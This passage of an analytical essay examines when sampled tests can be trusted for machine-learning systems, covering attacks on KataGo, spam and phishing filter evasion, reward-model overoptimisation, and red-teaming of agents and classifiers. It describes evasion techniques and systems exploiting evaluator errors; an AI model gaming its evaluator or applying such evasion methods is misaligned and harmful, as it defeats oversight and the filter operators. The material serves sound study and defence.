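People treat rings as a single category, and someone who knows how to deal with one ring can deal with them all. KataGo's network does not seem to have learned this category. By May 2024, KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for 17 months, but a longer ring was still enough to beat it. In the alternating training, each new adversary needed only small changes to the ring's size, its location or the stones inside it. If the network treats every variant as a separate problem, adversaries could keep finding new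 ones for a long time, even though a person would see only one problem. The gift attack shows that there are also other kinds of flaws. Researchers found it by starting from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to use rings.

Testers also cannot easily tell when they have found all of a program's flaws. Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries against the version of KataGo from the ninth round of alternating training. These adversaries won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits, and further training did not help. The adversary from the alternating training won 59% at 4,096 visits, so a tester who had seen only the two new adversaries might have wrongly concluded that deep search made the program safe. A lack of progress during training does not reliably show that an attack will fail, either. The original cyclic adversary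 made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

The most recent network in the published tests is from May 2024. That month, KataGo's developer began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which Tseng and colleagues did not test because they would have had to change their software. The later networks may have learned to recognize rings in general, or may only have trained on more examples of them. Their results against the old adversaries would look the same either way.

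## Who chooses the inputs

Researchers trained opponents for KataGo to find out whether anyone could beat it. Most narrow systems will never meet an opponent who tries that hard to defeat them. If nobody wants a system to fail, its operators can reasonably ask why they should care about its worst case.

### Systems that nobody is trying to fool

A crop-sorting machine photographs potatoes on a conveyor belt and rejects the rotten ones. A weather model takes temperature, pressure and wind readings from instruments and predicts tomorrow's weather. In both cases the inputs come from nature, through equipment the operators control, and nobody chooses them to make the system fail.

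*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that when there is an adversary, the way inputs change depends on the classifier itself. Inputs often change over time without an adversary too, and developers have methods for tracking those changes. A wet summer may bring a kind of rot that was missing from the test photographs, so the operators of a sorting machine should draw new samples every season. But the rot would have appeared whichever classifier they had bought. Until conditions change, a test on sampled inputs predicts the machine's error rate, as it does in the bolt-sorting factory.

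Defending such a system against attack could make it worse, because robust classifiers usually lose some accuracy on unaltered photographs. A farm that accepted a similar loss in its sorting machine would throw away more good potatoes to gain protection it didn't need.

However, whether a system has an adversary depends on who gains from its mistakes, and that can change while the task stays the same. Suppose a food company starts using the potato classifier to decide how much to pay each farmer. Farmers then earn more when the classifier overrates their potatoes, and they choose which potatoes to deliver and how to prepare them. If an insurer pays out whenever a rain gauge records a dry month, a policyholder has a reason to cover the gauge. Staff who type in data are usually trustworthy, but perhaps less so if their manager pays them for each form the system accepts. The original tests would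 not reveal any of these changes.

### How real attackers work

Even where attackers exist, they may not use the methods in research papers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore given little priority to the defences that researchers propose. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

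Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to find phishing websites, which imitate genuine sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check. The researchers found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training set. In a small sample of the rest, they found evasion techniques known for decades.

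Skilled people can also find adversarial inputs without using gradients. In a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could not look inside, using as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so counting attempts leaves out an important part of the effort, the attacker's time.

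Attackers often have to get past more than a classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many test inputs. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, which probably makes it hard for a spammer to tell why an attempt failed. Apruzzese and colleagues think a defence should aim to raise the attacker's costs, since attackers choose the cheapest method and give up if every method is too expensive.

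*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies similar reasoning to systems that detect network intruders. Outsiders cannot read such a detector's parameters, and its operators do not let them query it. The measurements it uses also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely. The paper cites no real attack that used gradients.

This evidence bears on how attackers search for failures, and much less on whether attackers exist. Criminals designed the phishing pages to deceive, and decades-old tricks were enough to make a modern detector uncertain. The evidence is incomplete because an incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and the experts who checked uncertain pages never saw the phishing pages that the detector confidently accepted. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude "We cannot prove it (yet)"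 on the question of whether real attackers compute gradients. Attackers' success with simple methods is hardly reassuring for anyone who relies on sampled tests.

### Spam, malware and phishing

Spam filters have always faced adversaries. Dalvi and colleagues studied a common type called naive Bayes, which weights each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights and blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold.

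Researchers treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that will get a message through, and makes them only if they cost less than the message will earn. In the simplest version, the spammer can add up to 20 words to a message but cannot remove any. The researchers used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 after the simulated spammer added words. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

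Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that takes the spammer's strategy into account. For each message, it adds up the probabilities of the spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one. It missed 93 spam messages when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms. The ordinary filter had missed 94 without any attack. But the calculation assumes that both sides know each other's costs and that the spammer does not know the filter has changed.

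When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, the game never reached a stable state. Once spammers had used certain innocent words heavily, those words became signs of spam and the spammers dropped them. The words then became signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammers returned to them.

Ordinary changes in mail did much less harm than changes made to defeat the filter. When Dalvi and colleagues trained filters on one collection of mail and tested them on another, the filters did only marginally worse than when they were trained and tested on the same collection. A sampled test would therefore have been a fair guide to how a filter would handle mail from a new source, but not mail written to defeat it.

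In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) gave their simulated spammer much less information. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, one using naive Bayes and the other using maximum entropy, a method that chooses the word weights that best predict the labels. With both filters set to block the same share of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages.

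Adding random dictionary words made a spammer's messages look more like spam, because so much real spam already contained random words. Words that are common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better. About 112 of these would get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter, and 149 would do the same against a maximum entropy filter.

Spammers who can send test messages and see which ones get through need far fewer words. After about 62,000 test messages, 29 words were enough against naive Bayes, and after about 69,000, nine were enough against maximum entropy. A simpler search that used only three or four thousand test messages found lists from which 59 words were enough against naive Bayes and 20 against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for someone who plans to send ten million, though even 10,000 might be too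 many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Their paper *Adversarial Learning* describes efficient ways to learn enough about filters of this type to attack them. A developer who compared the two filters on ordinary mail would have chosen maximum entropy, which was much easier to defeat once the spammer could send test messages.

Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy that Lowd and Meek found. Their attacks with tested words cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63% to 99.9%. After retraining on messages altered in the same way, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attacks. But Lowd and Meek did not let the spammer search again for words that would defeat the retrained filters, and KataGo's defences failed when attackers searched again. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that developers can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words.

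Detectors of malicious files have the same problem. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues successfully attacked PDF detectors built for research. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines a detector in commercial-scale use. Its attack repeatedly uses gradients to choose promising changes to a file, tries several and keeps the best. Trying more changes at each step helps only up to a point. If attackers who do not use gradients follow the same procedure but pick changes at random, as the paper assumes, denying them access to the gradients makes the search less efficient but does not prevent it.

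Criminals also alter inputs that detectors rely on. Many detectors look for logos to work out which company a page is imitating. One phishing page, documented in 2025, copied Facebook's login form but showed the company's name in capital letters and a different font, which a hurried visitor might not notice.

### Training against an evaluator

A training process can act as an adversary, just as a person can. When developers train a system to score well with an automatic evaluator, training tends to produce answers that exploit the evaluator's errors, because an answer the evaluator overrates scores as well as a good one.

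Developers of language models often use a reward model, a narrow system trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this adjustment goes too far. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model's answers against a smaller reward model and scored the results with the large one.

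The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. To measure how far this moves the answers from the language model's usual ones, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d defined as the square root of KL, the average true quality followed the curve

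true quality = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and zero is the language model's average quality before optimisation. Quality rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Meanwhile the smaller reward model's score keeps rising, so developers who looked only at that score would see steady improvement.

Because d grows slowly with n, best-of-n does serious damage only when n is very large. If quality peaked at the best of 100 answers, the formula implies that developers would have to choose from about five million to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues derived the formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself and can move its answers much further, they found a similar curve, d × (α − β × ln d).

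Results for single questions are less regular. In one example, a language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and a small reward model and a large one scored its answers. Of ten answers, the small model scored "A sponge" highest. Of 100, it scored a sentence about tornadoes highest, far above the sponge, but the large model scored that sentence far below the sponge. Of 30,000, the small model's top answer was a sentence about potholes, which the large model scored slightly above the sponge.

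Random errors in the reward model cannot easily explain the fall in quality. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high score then selects equally for quality and noise, so true quality still rises, on average by half a point for each extra point of score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimised answers becoming unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped improving the answers.

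The third premise of the argument for testing fails here without any hostile intent. A held-out test measures how a reward model scores answers like those in its training data, but optimisation replaces these with other answers. The test still has some use, because Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with similar results on held-out comparisons perform about equally well under optimisation. Larger reward models and more training data also helped. But the language models in these experiments could not deliberately manipulate a reward model, and the researchers warn that their formulas may not apply to systems that can.

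### Can limited optimisation keep an evaluator reliable?

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit involved in the KataGo attacks, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that many plans for making a powerful AI system safe rely on helper models that train or check it. If the helpers have exploitable errors, the main system may learn to exploit them. It need not be very sophisticated, since the program that beat KataGo was otherwise a beginner at Go.

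FAR.AI's risk ratings are judgements rather than measurements, based on how able the main system is to exploit the helper and how much incentive it has to do so. FAR.AI considers the risk high when the helper's scores directly guide training, as with a reward model. The risk is lower when developers train a system to imitate human examples, because that training doesn't reward finding unusual answers. An auditing tool used only once, after training, also creates little incentive to exploit it. But developers are unlikely to abandon an expensive system that fails an audit. They will probably change its training and audit it again, and each new attempt increases the chance that the system passes because of an error in the tool.

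A critic replied online that a reward model only has to be right about the answers that the current language model gives, not about every possible answer. If training starts to exploit an error, the bad answers appear among those that people review, and the reviewers' corrections go into the next version of the reward model. Developers then need some extra human feedback to fix the weakness, and they have a commercial reason to fix it because the weakness makes their product worse. The critic also expected more capable models to learn from fewer corrections.

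The formula for reinforcement learning gives this reply some support. Suppose developers use k reward models in turn, training each on fresh feedback, and optimise over a distance of only d/k against each one. The total becomes

true quality = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

so retraining adds βd ln k. Each new reward model returns the process to the early part of the curve, where optimisation still improves quality. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. They did not test it, and they expect it to fail when k is too large. Retraining also does nothing about the errors that α captures, such as random noise.

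Developers can also limit optimisation by penalising the model for moving away from the original language model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. It prevented some damage but did not produce better answers at a given distance from the original, though the researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

The critic suggested that developers could avoid the problem by training the language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation with these methods too, using another language model, GPT-4, to judge the answers. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a rise and fall in quality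 both with and without a reward model.

Defenders of the FAR.AI argument doubt that feedback will always arrive in time. If people must correct almost every error separately, they may need far more examples than they can supply, especially when a system is learning to do things that no person can do. People can also misjudge which answers are good, and then their corrections will not help. The critic's reply seems convincing when people can judge the answers reliably and developers retrain often. It does not hold for an evaluator that developers test once and then leave unchanged while other systems train against it.

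### Services that supply other services

Drexler's economy of AI services would contain many evaluators, because one service's output is often another's input. Suppose a manufacturer asks a design service for 1,000 versions of a bicycle frame and orders the one that a screening service rates safest. The manufacturer has carried out best-of-1,000 selection against the screening service, even though nobody has tried to deceive it. The screening service is more likely to have overrated the chosen frame than a typical one.

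Competition can apply the same pressure over a longer period. Design companies will keep the versions of their software whose frames get good ratings and drop the others. After many updates, the frames may look very different from those in the screening service's original test. Drexler argued that components without wider goals have no incentive to deceive their testers. Even if this were true of every design service, the frames that reach the customer would increasingly be ones that the screening service overrates.

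Drexler's separation of development from use has a drawback here, because design companies can keep optimising against a released version of the screening service until it is upgraded. Frequent upgrades would correct some of the errors that the companies have learned to exploit, but each upgrade is a new program that developers have to test again.

The checks between services that Drexler recommends help less if suppliers are paid according to the checker's verdict, because they will then optimise against the checker as well. The manufacturer could instead keep one evaluator out of selection and use it only to inspect a random sample of the chosen frames, much as Gao and colleagues used their large reward model. If this evaluator's ratings fall while the screening service's ratings rise, the manufacturer knows something has gone wrong.

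Many connections between services involve no such pressure. For example, a speech-recognition service may supply transcripts to a program that sorts them by topic. If nobody trains or chooses the speech service according to how the transcripts are sorted, its mistakes will match the sorting program's weaknesses only by chance. Developers can then test the sorting program on a sample of transcripts and trust the result until the speech service changes.

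| Who controls the input | What they gain from a failure | How far to trust sampled tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nature, through the operator's own equipment | Nothing | As far as the sample size allows, with new samples when conditions change |
| Trusted staff | Usually nothing | The same, unless their pay or workload depends on the answer |
| A supplier whose payment depends on the answer | A higher price | As a starting point, with independent checks on what suppliers send |
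| A spammer or other criminal | Money or access | For inputs like past ones, but not for attacks designed after the test |
| A system in training against an evaluator | A higher score | For answers close to those in the test, and less as optimisation continues |
| Another service, chosen for its ratings | More business | Only with frequent retesting and an evaluator kept out of the selection |
| Another service, with no stake in the answer | Nothing | Well, until that service changes |

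## Testing by searching for failures

If attackers can choose a system's inputs, so can testers. Before release, testers can search for failures as an attacker would and fix the ones they find. Security specialists call a group that plays the attacker a red team and the group that defends against it a blue team.

Drexler counts red teams among the advantages of building AI from separate services. He notes that developers of complex systems already compare rival proposals, send designs out for independent review and, where appropriate, set a red team against a blue team. These practices require checkers that are independent of what they check, and he expects diverse, task-focused services to provide them naturally. He mentions an argument that general agents might not, because agents that end up with the same knowledge and way of making decisions are in effect one agent. He adds that each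 of these adversarial services "scales to the superintelligent limit", so the checkers can presumably become as capable as the systems they check.

This proposal avoids the third premise of the argument for testing. Testers assume that they can search for failures at least as well as later attackers, instead of assuming that their inputs resemble those the system will meet. More capable AI does not guarantee this, because it helps attackers as well. Testers search first, and they can usually read the system's parameters. But attackers need to find only one failure, and they can wait for better tools while the released system stays the same.

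The benefit of using several testers depends on how independent they are. If five testers each independently have a one in ten chance of missing a flaw, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they all use the same attack method, or built their testing services on the same underlying model, the chance that all five miss it could be close to one in ten. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with redundant programs that vote on an output, where confirming independence took about as much testing as confirming reliability.

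### What a failed search shows

A failure is easy to confirm because anyone can run the input again and see the wrong answer. A search that finds no failures shows only that this method, with this amount of effort, didn't find any.

A search that finds no flaws is more reassuring if it was likely to find any that existed. Suppose testers think a system has a 50% chance of having an exploitable flaw, and their search finds such flaws 90% of the time. If the search finds nothing, that chance drops to about 9%. It would drop only to about 41% if the search found such flaws 30% of the time.

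Testers rarely know how likely a search is to find a flaw that exists. They can plant flaws and count how many the search finds, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. When a random test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the average failure rate, but no similar formula bounds the worst case when a search finds none. KataGo's later networks, for example, resisted known attacks, but a newly trained attack beat them.

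### Random and adversarial tests of trained agents

Searching finds failures much faster than sampling. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, compared the two methods on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car round a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent kept a human-like body standing from a random starting pose and failed if the body fell. They trained five agents for each task and measured how many episodes, or complete runs, each method needed on average to find a failure.

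| | Random testing | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, median agent | 1,000 episodes (2.7 hours) | 5 episodes (1.1 minutes) |
| Driving, range over five agents | 200 to 2,700 | 3 to 11 |
| Humanoid, median agent | 110,000 episodes (77 hours) | 33 episodes (6 minutes) |
| Humanoid, range over five agents | 60,000 to 180,000 | 19 to 56 |

Training the adversary took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Including that time, the adversary was still 27 times as fast on driving and 61 times as fast on the humanoid.

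The humanoid agents had trained for just under 300,000 episodes. If developers had then tested the median agent on a tenth as many random episodes, they would have had about a three in four chance of seeing no failures.

An adversary cannot easily learn from failures that occur once in 110,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues therefore used versions of the agent saved earlier in its training, which failed much more often. They trained a network on these versions to predict the chance of failure from any starting condition. The adversary then drew many random starting conditions, ran the finished agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

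The method assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same circumstances as its weaker versions. If training removes the common failures and leaves an unrelated rare one, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong places. The researchers also tried a simpler adversary that replayed every starting condition on which the agent had failed during training. It often found failures faster than random testing, but it found none in one humanoid agent, because that agent had learned to handle the replayed cases and still failed on others.

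Testers can also use the search to estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary use, through importance sampling. If the search makes a certain starting condition ten times as common as usual, testers count each failure from it as one tenth of a failure. To be 95% sure that an estimate was within a factor of three of the true rate, testers needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. But if the predictor wrongly treats some failing conditions as safe, the search will rarely visit them and the estimate will usually be too low.

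These estimates help developers choose what to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 had never failed, so the testers had no basis for choosing among them. Using the adversarial estimates, they identified a version that was over three times as reliable.

A search that collects many different failures tells developers more about a system's weaknesses than one that stops at the first. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes such a search for TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The search divides the pitch into 160 zones by the ball's position. For each zone, it stores the situation in which TiZero does worst compared with another player program. It then alters stored situations at random and keeps any that are worse still. The stored situations show developers where the program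 is weak. One failure it found involved the offside rule.

Uesato and colleagues limited their adversary to starting conditions from the distribution on which the agent had trained. A real attacker might build a track that the random generator would never produce.

### Systems that look equal in ordinary tests

Adversarial tests can also separate systems that sampled tests cannot tell apart. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to make a narrow text classifier reliable enough for tasks where a single failure would be catastrophic. They used a harmless stand-in task, in which a language model continued a story by one sentence and the classifier had to block any continuation where a character was injured. They counted any injury the classifier let through as a catastrophe.

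The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled excerpts, mostly from a collection of fan fiction. They then attacked it in three rounds and added the results to its training data. In the first round, contractors wrote excerpts describing injuries that the classifier failed to detect. In the second, another language model paraphrased the contractors' successful attacks. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the injury score.

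The extra training made no visible difference on an ordinary test. Of 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier and the one that had gone through all three rounds each missed two of these. The researchers could set both classifiers so strictly that they blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, because the language model could write another sentence.

The difference appeared when the researchers measured how long contractors took, on average, to find a new failure.

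| | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attackers needed to find a failure, whether or not they had the tool. But it didn't make the classifier reliable in the intended sense, since a contractor with the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day.

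The remaining failures were somewhat milder. Ziegler and colleagues had one researcher rate ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which one each attack had fooled. The worst attack on the original classifier clearly implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst on the final classifier only hinted that a character's father had died. Attacks that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, which suggests that the extra training had not introduced the weaknesses they exploited.

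A recent experiment found a similar gap between ordinary and adversarial results in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game in which players hold hidden cards and fight with decks they built in advance. ByteRL, which won the game's 2022 competition, plays without searching ahead. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) built an agent that does search. It considers several plans for its turn, guesses many possible sets of hidden cards for the opponent, simulates one reply in each case, and carries out the plan with the best average result.

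When the searching agent treated every available card as equally likely to be in the opponent's deck, it won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two seemed equally strong. Rubin then trained an attacker against a frozen copy of each, following a published attack on ByteRL. The attacker eventually won 90.1% of its games against ByteRL but only 61.9% against the searching agent.

Rubin trained only one attacker against each program, so some of the difference could be due to luck in training. The searching agent also had different settings in the two tests. It guessed 64 sets of hidden cards in the head-to-head games but only 16 against the attacker, though there it knew which cards were in the opponent's deck. In other games that knowledge raised its share of wins against ByteRL to 59.6%, so the attacked version may have been the stronger program. When Rubin trained another attacker against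 an agent that knew the deck and guessed 64 sets, the attacker won 69.3%. With one run each, the difference between 61.9% and 69.3% could be real or due to chance. Rubin did not attack the version that played under official competition conditions. But a gap of 28 points is large, and it agrees with the evidence from Go that results against ordinary opponents are a poor guide to results against an opponent trained to win.

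### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Testers can try to estimate a failure probability that is too small for random sampling to measure, instead of looking for a single failure. Most methods for this use near misses, which are far more common than failures.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapts a method called multilevel splitting. It requires a score that rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure and reaches zero when the failure occurs. Testers draw, say, 10,000 random inputs and keep the 1,000 with the highest scores. They copy these until they have 10,000 again, then move each copy about in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the lowest score they kept. The result is a fresh sample from the riskiest tenth of the original distribution. Repeating the procedure gives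 the riskiest hundredth, the riskiest thousandth and so on:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(failure given the last level)

If the testers go through seven levels, keeping one input in ten at each, and then find that 30% of the inputs cause failures, they estimate the probability of failure as 0.1⁷ × 0.3, or 3 × 10⁻⁸.

The work grows with the number of zeros in the failure probability, rather than with the number of random inputs needed to find a failure. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 small steps for each, one level takes about ten million runs of the network, so ten levels take about 100 million runs and reach a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Random sampling would need ten billion runs, on average, to find one failure that rare.

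Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had written 500 requirements for the network and proved mathematically that it could violate 172 of them. Ten billion random inputs produced no violation for eight of the 172. Multilevel splitting found violations for all 172, in about three seconds per requirement instead of three minutes. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that researchers have also used the method to estimate how often self-driving software fails.

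Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a harder version of the problem. They tested methods for estimating how often a language model would output a particular unlikely token (a word or part of a word) when given random inputs. They used three small models that predict the next token in a text, and eight kinds of input, such as strings of Python code. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

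Two of the methods use importance sampling, so they have to search for inputs that produce the token. Two others, called activation extrapolation, don't search for such inputs. They record the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to them, and calculate how much of the distribution lies where the model would output the token.

Testers can extrapolate to estimate how often the ship-and-truck classifier fails, even if they never see a failure. The classifier gives a photograph of a ship a score of 1 and would answer "truck" if the score fell below zero. Testers make 1,000 random changes to the photograph, moving each value up or down by 8 steps. The label never changes, but the scores vary around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.174. A failure therefore lies 1/0.174, or 5.75, standard deviations below the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution,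 the probability of a failure is about 4.4 × 10⁻⁹, the earlier figure of one in 220 million.

Small measurement errors have a large effect on the estimate this far from the average. If the testers had measured the standard deviation as 0.18, they would have estimated a failure rate of one in 72 million. Assuming a normal distribution is also safe here only because each score is the sum of 3,072 small, independent shifts. A deep network's scores may have a distribution with a much thicker tail, in which case the formula would greatly underestimate the failure rate.

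Importance sampling did better overall than extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's experiments, and both did better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth pursuing, because importance sampling only works if the search finds an example. When finding one is very hard, it gives an estimate of zero, just as an unsuccessful red team reports no failures. Parulekar and Liu report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens. The better of the two extrapolation methods avoided zeros but tended to overestimate rare probabilities.

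Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal numbers instead of its text. It was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily, as they might in a check for catastrophic failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in a sample. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has its own probability of producing a given bad answer. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, consistent with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. From a limited sample, they could forecast the highest probability among up to a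 thousand times as many queries.

### What a small probability means to an attacker

All these methods estimate a probability under a stated distribution of inputs. The estimate limits what an adversary can do only if something limits how far the adversary can depart from that distribution. Suppose an adversary can make any input at most M times as common as it was in the test distribution. If the failure probability in the test was p, then

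failure rate under attack ≤ M × p

This gives a useful guarantee when selection is weak. A manufacturer who picks one bicycle frame out of 1,000 is at most 1,000 times as likely to end up with any given design as one who takes a single frame at random. If the screening service badly overrates one frame in a billion, the manufacturer has at most a one-in-a-million chance of picking such a frame. Random sampling could hardly establish a rate as low as one in a billion, so methods for estimating rare failures help here.

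The guarantee does not hold when attackers can construct their inputs. The estimate of one in 220 million for the ship photograph is correct, but an attacker who calculates the gradient changes the label on the first attempt. A random draw would pick any particular near-copy with a probability of about 10⁻³⁷⁸⁰, but an attacker can submit that copy with certainty. To rule out that attacker, testers would have to show that p is below 10⁻³⁷⁸⁰. In one experiment with handwritten digits, Webb and colleagues treated any probability below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ as zero.

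Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit situations with an effective adversary, where the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. The failing inputs could even have a total probability of exactly zero under the chosen distribution, just as a point picked at random from a square has zero probability of landing on a given line.

Estimates based on near misses also depend on failures giving some warning. Uesato and colleagues decided against the classical methods because their simulators showed only whether the agent had failed. A hidden flaw such as the secret checksum gives no warning in the system's answers, so extrapolating from those answers would miss it.

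Wu and Hilton propose that developers could train a system to reduce the estimated probability of a bad output. This use does not require the estimates to bound an attacker directly. Adversarial training is a special case in which the estimate comes from failures that a search has found. A good extrapolation method might let developers reduce the probability of failures that nobody can find. Existing methods are not good enough for that, and they say that stronger worst-case guarantees will need new ones.

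### The cost of an attack

A red team can measure how much effort it needed to make a system fail. Ziegler and colleagues suggest using this measure when failure rates are too low to measure. Effort can be measured in time, as with their contractors, or in money, computing power or number of queries. This is more useful than a probability for many practical decisions, because an operator can compare the cost of an attack with what an attacker would gain. If contractors earn $20 an hour, finding a new failure of Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier costs about $9. That might deter someone who wants to get a fictional injury past the classifier, but not someone who can sell the result for $100.

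The measured time to find a failure is an upper limit on how long the best attacker would need. The tool shows how quickly better methods can lower that limit. Adversarial training raised the time for contractors without the tool from 20 minutes to 44, but with the tool they needed only 26. Attackers who acquired the tool while the developers were hardening the classifier would have noticed little change in how long they needed.

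Skill matters as well as tools. The researchers attacked the classifiers with the same tool as the contractors but found more serious failures, partly because they used different rules of thumb. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the more robust classifiers. A developer who relied on the contractors would have underestimated how bad the remaining failures were.

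Finding a failure can also take far more effort than using it. An attacker who spends 26 minutes finding one failing input can submit it a thousand times, or give it to others, unless the operator notices and blocks it. Average effort per failure is therefore a sensible measure only where each failure works once or operators repair the system quickly.

Drexler's claim that red teams scale with AI capability is more convincing if testing continues after release. The effort contractors needed to find failures in 2022 with a word-replacement tool is a poor guide to the effort an attacker would need with a much more capable language model writing the attacks. Better testing services can measure how much easier attacks have become, but they cannot make attacks harder without changing the system. A developer who wants to keep relying on the original result would have to repeat the search whenever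 attack methods improve, and perhaps withdraw a system that had passed every earlier test.

Repeating the search is easier for some systems than for others. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on attacks made slow progress even when the attacks were limited to small changes to images, and that the move to general-purpose language models has made the problems less clearly defined and defences harder to evaluate. A researcher testing an image classifier can state exactly which changes an attacker may make and check automatically whether an attack has succeeded, whereas people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

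A bounded task does help testers here. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a simulator records whether a car has hit a wall, so a program can run millions of attacks without anyone judging the results. The injury classifier also had a single task, but contractors had to read every successful attack to confirm that someone in the story had been hurt.

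## Filters, exhaustive checks and proofs

A bounded task usually doesn't come with a bounded set of inputs, although the argument for testing narrow systems assumes that it does. Developers can try to bound the inputs by refusing any they did not intend. If few enough inputs remain, or if the network is simple enough to reason about, they can check every input instead of a sample.

### Learned filters

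Developers train classifiers because they cannot write a rule that separates photographs of ships from everything else. The obvious filter is therefore another trained network, a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An adversary then needs an input that fools two narrow classifiers at once.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tests ten detectors from seven papers. Some were second networks trained to tell natural images from attacked ones. Others looked for unusual statistics in the image, or blurred it before classifying it. The paper considers an attacker who does not know about the detector, one who knows its parameters, and one who knows only how the developers trained it.

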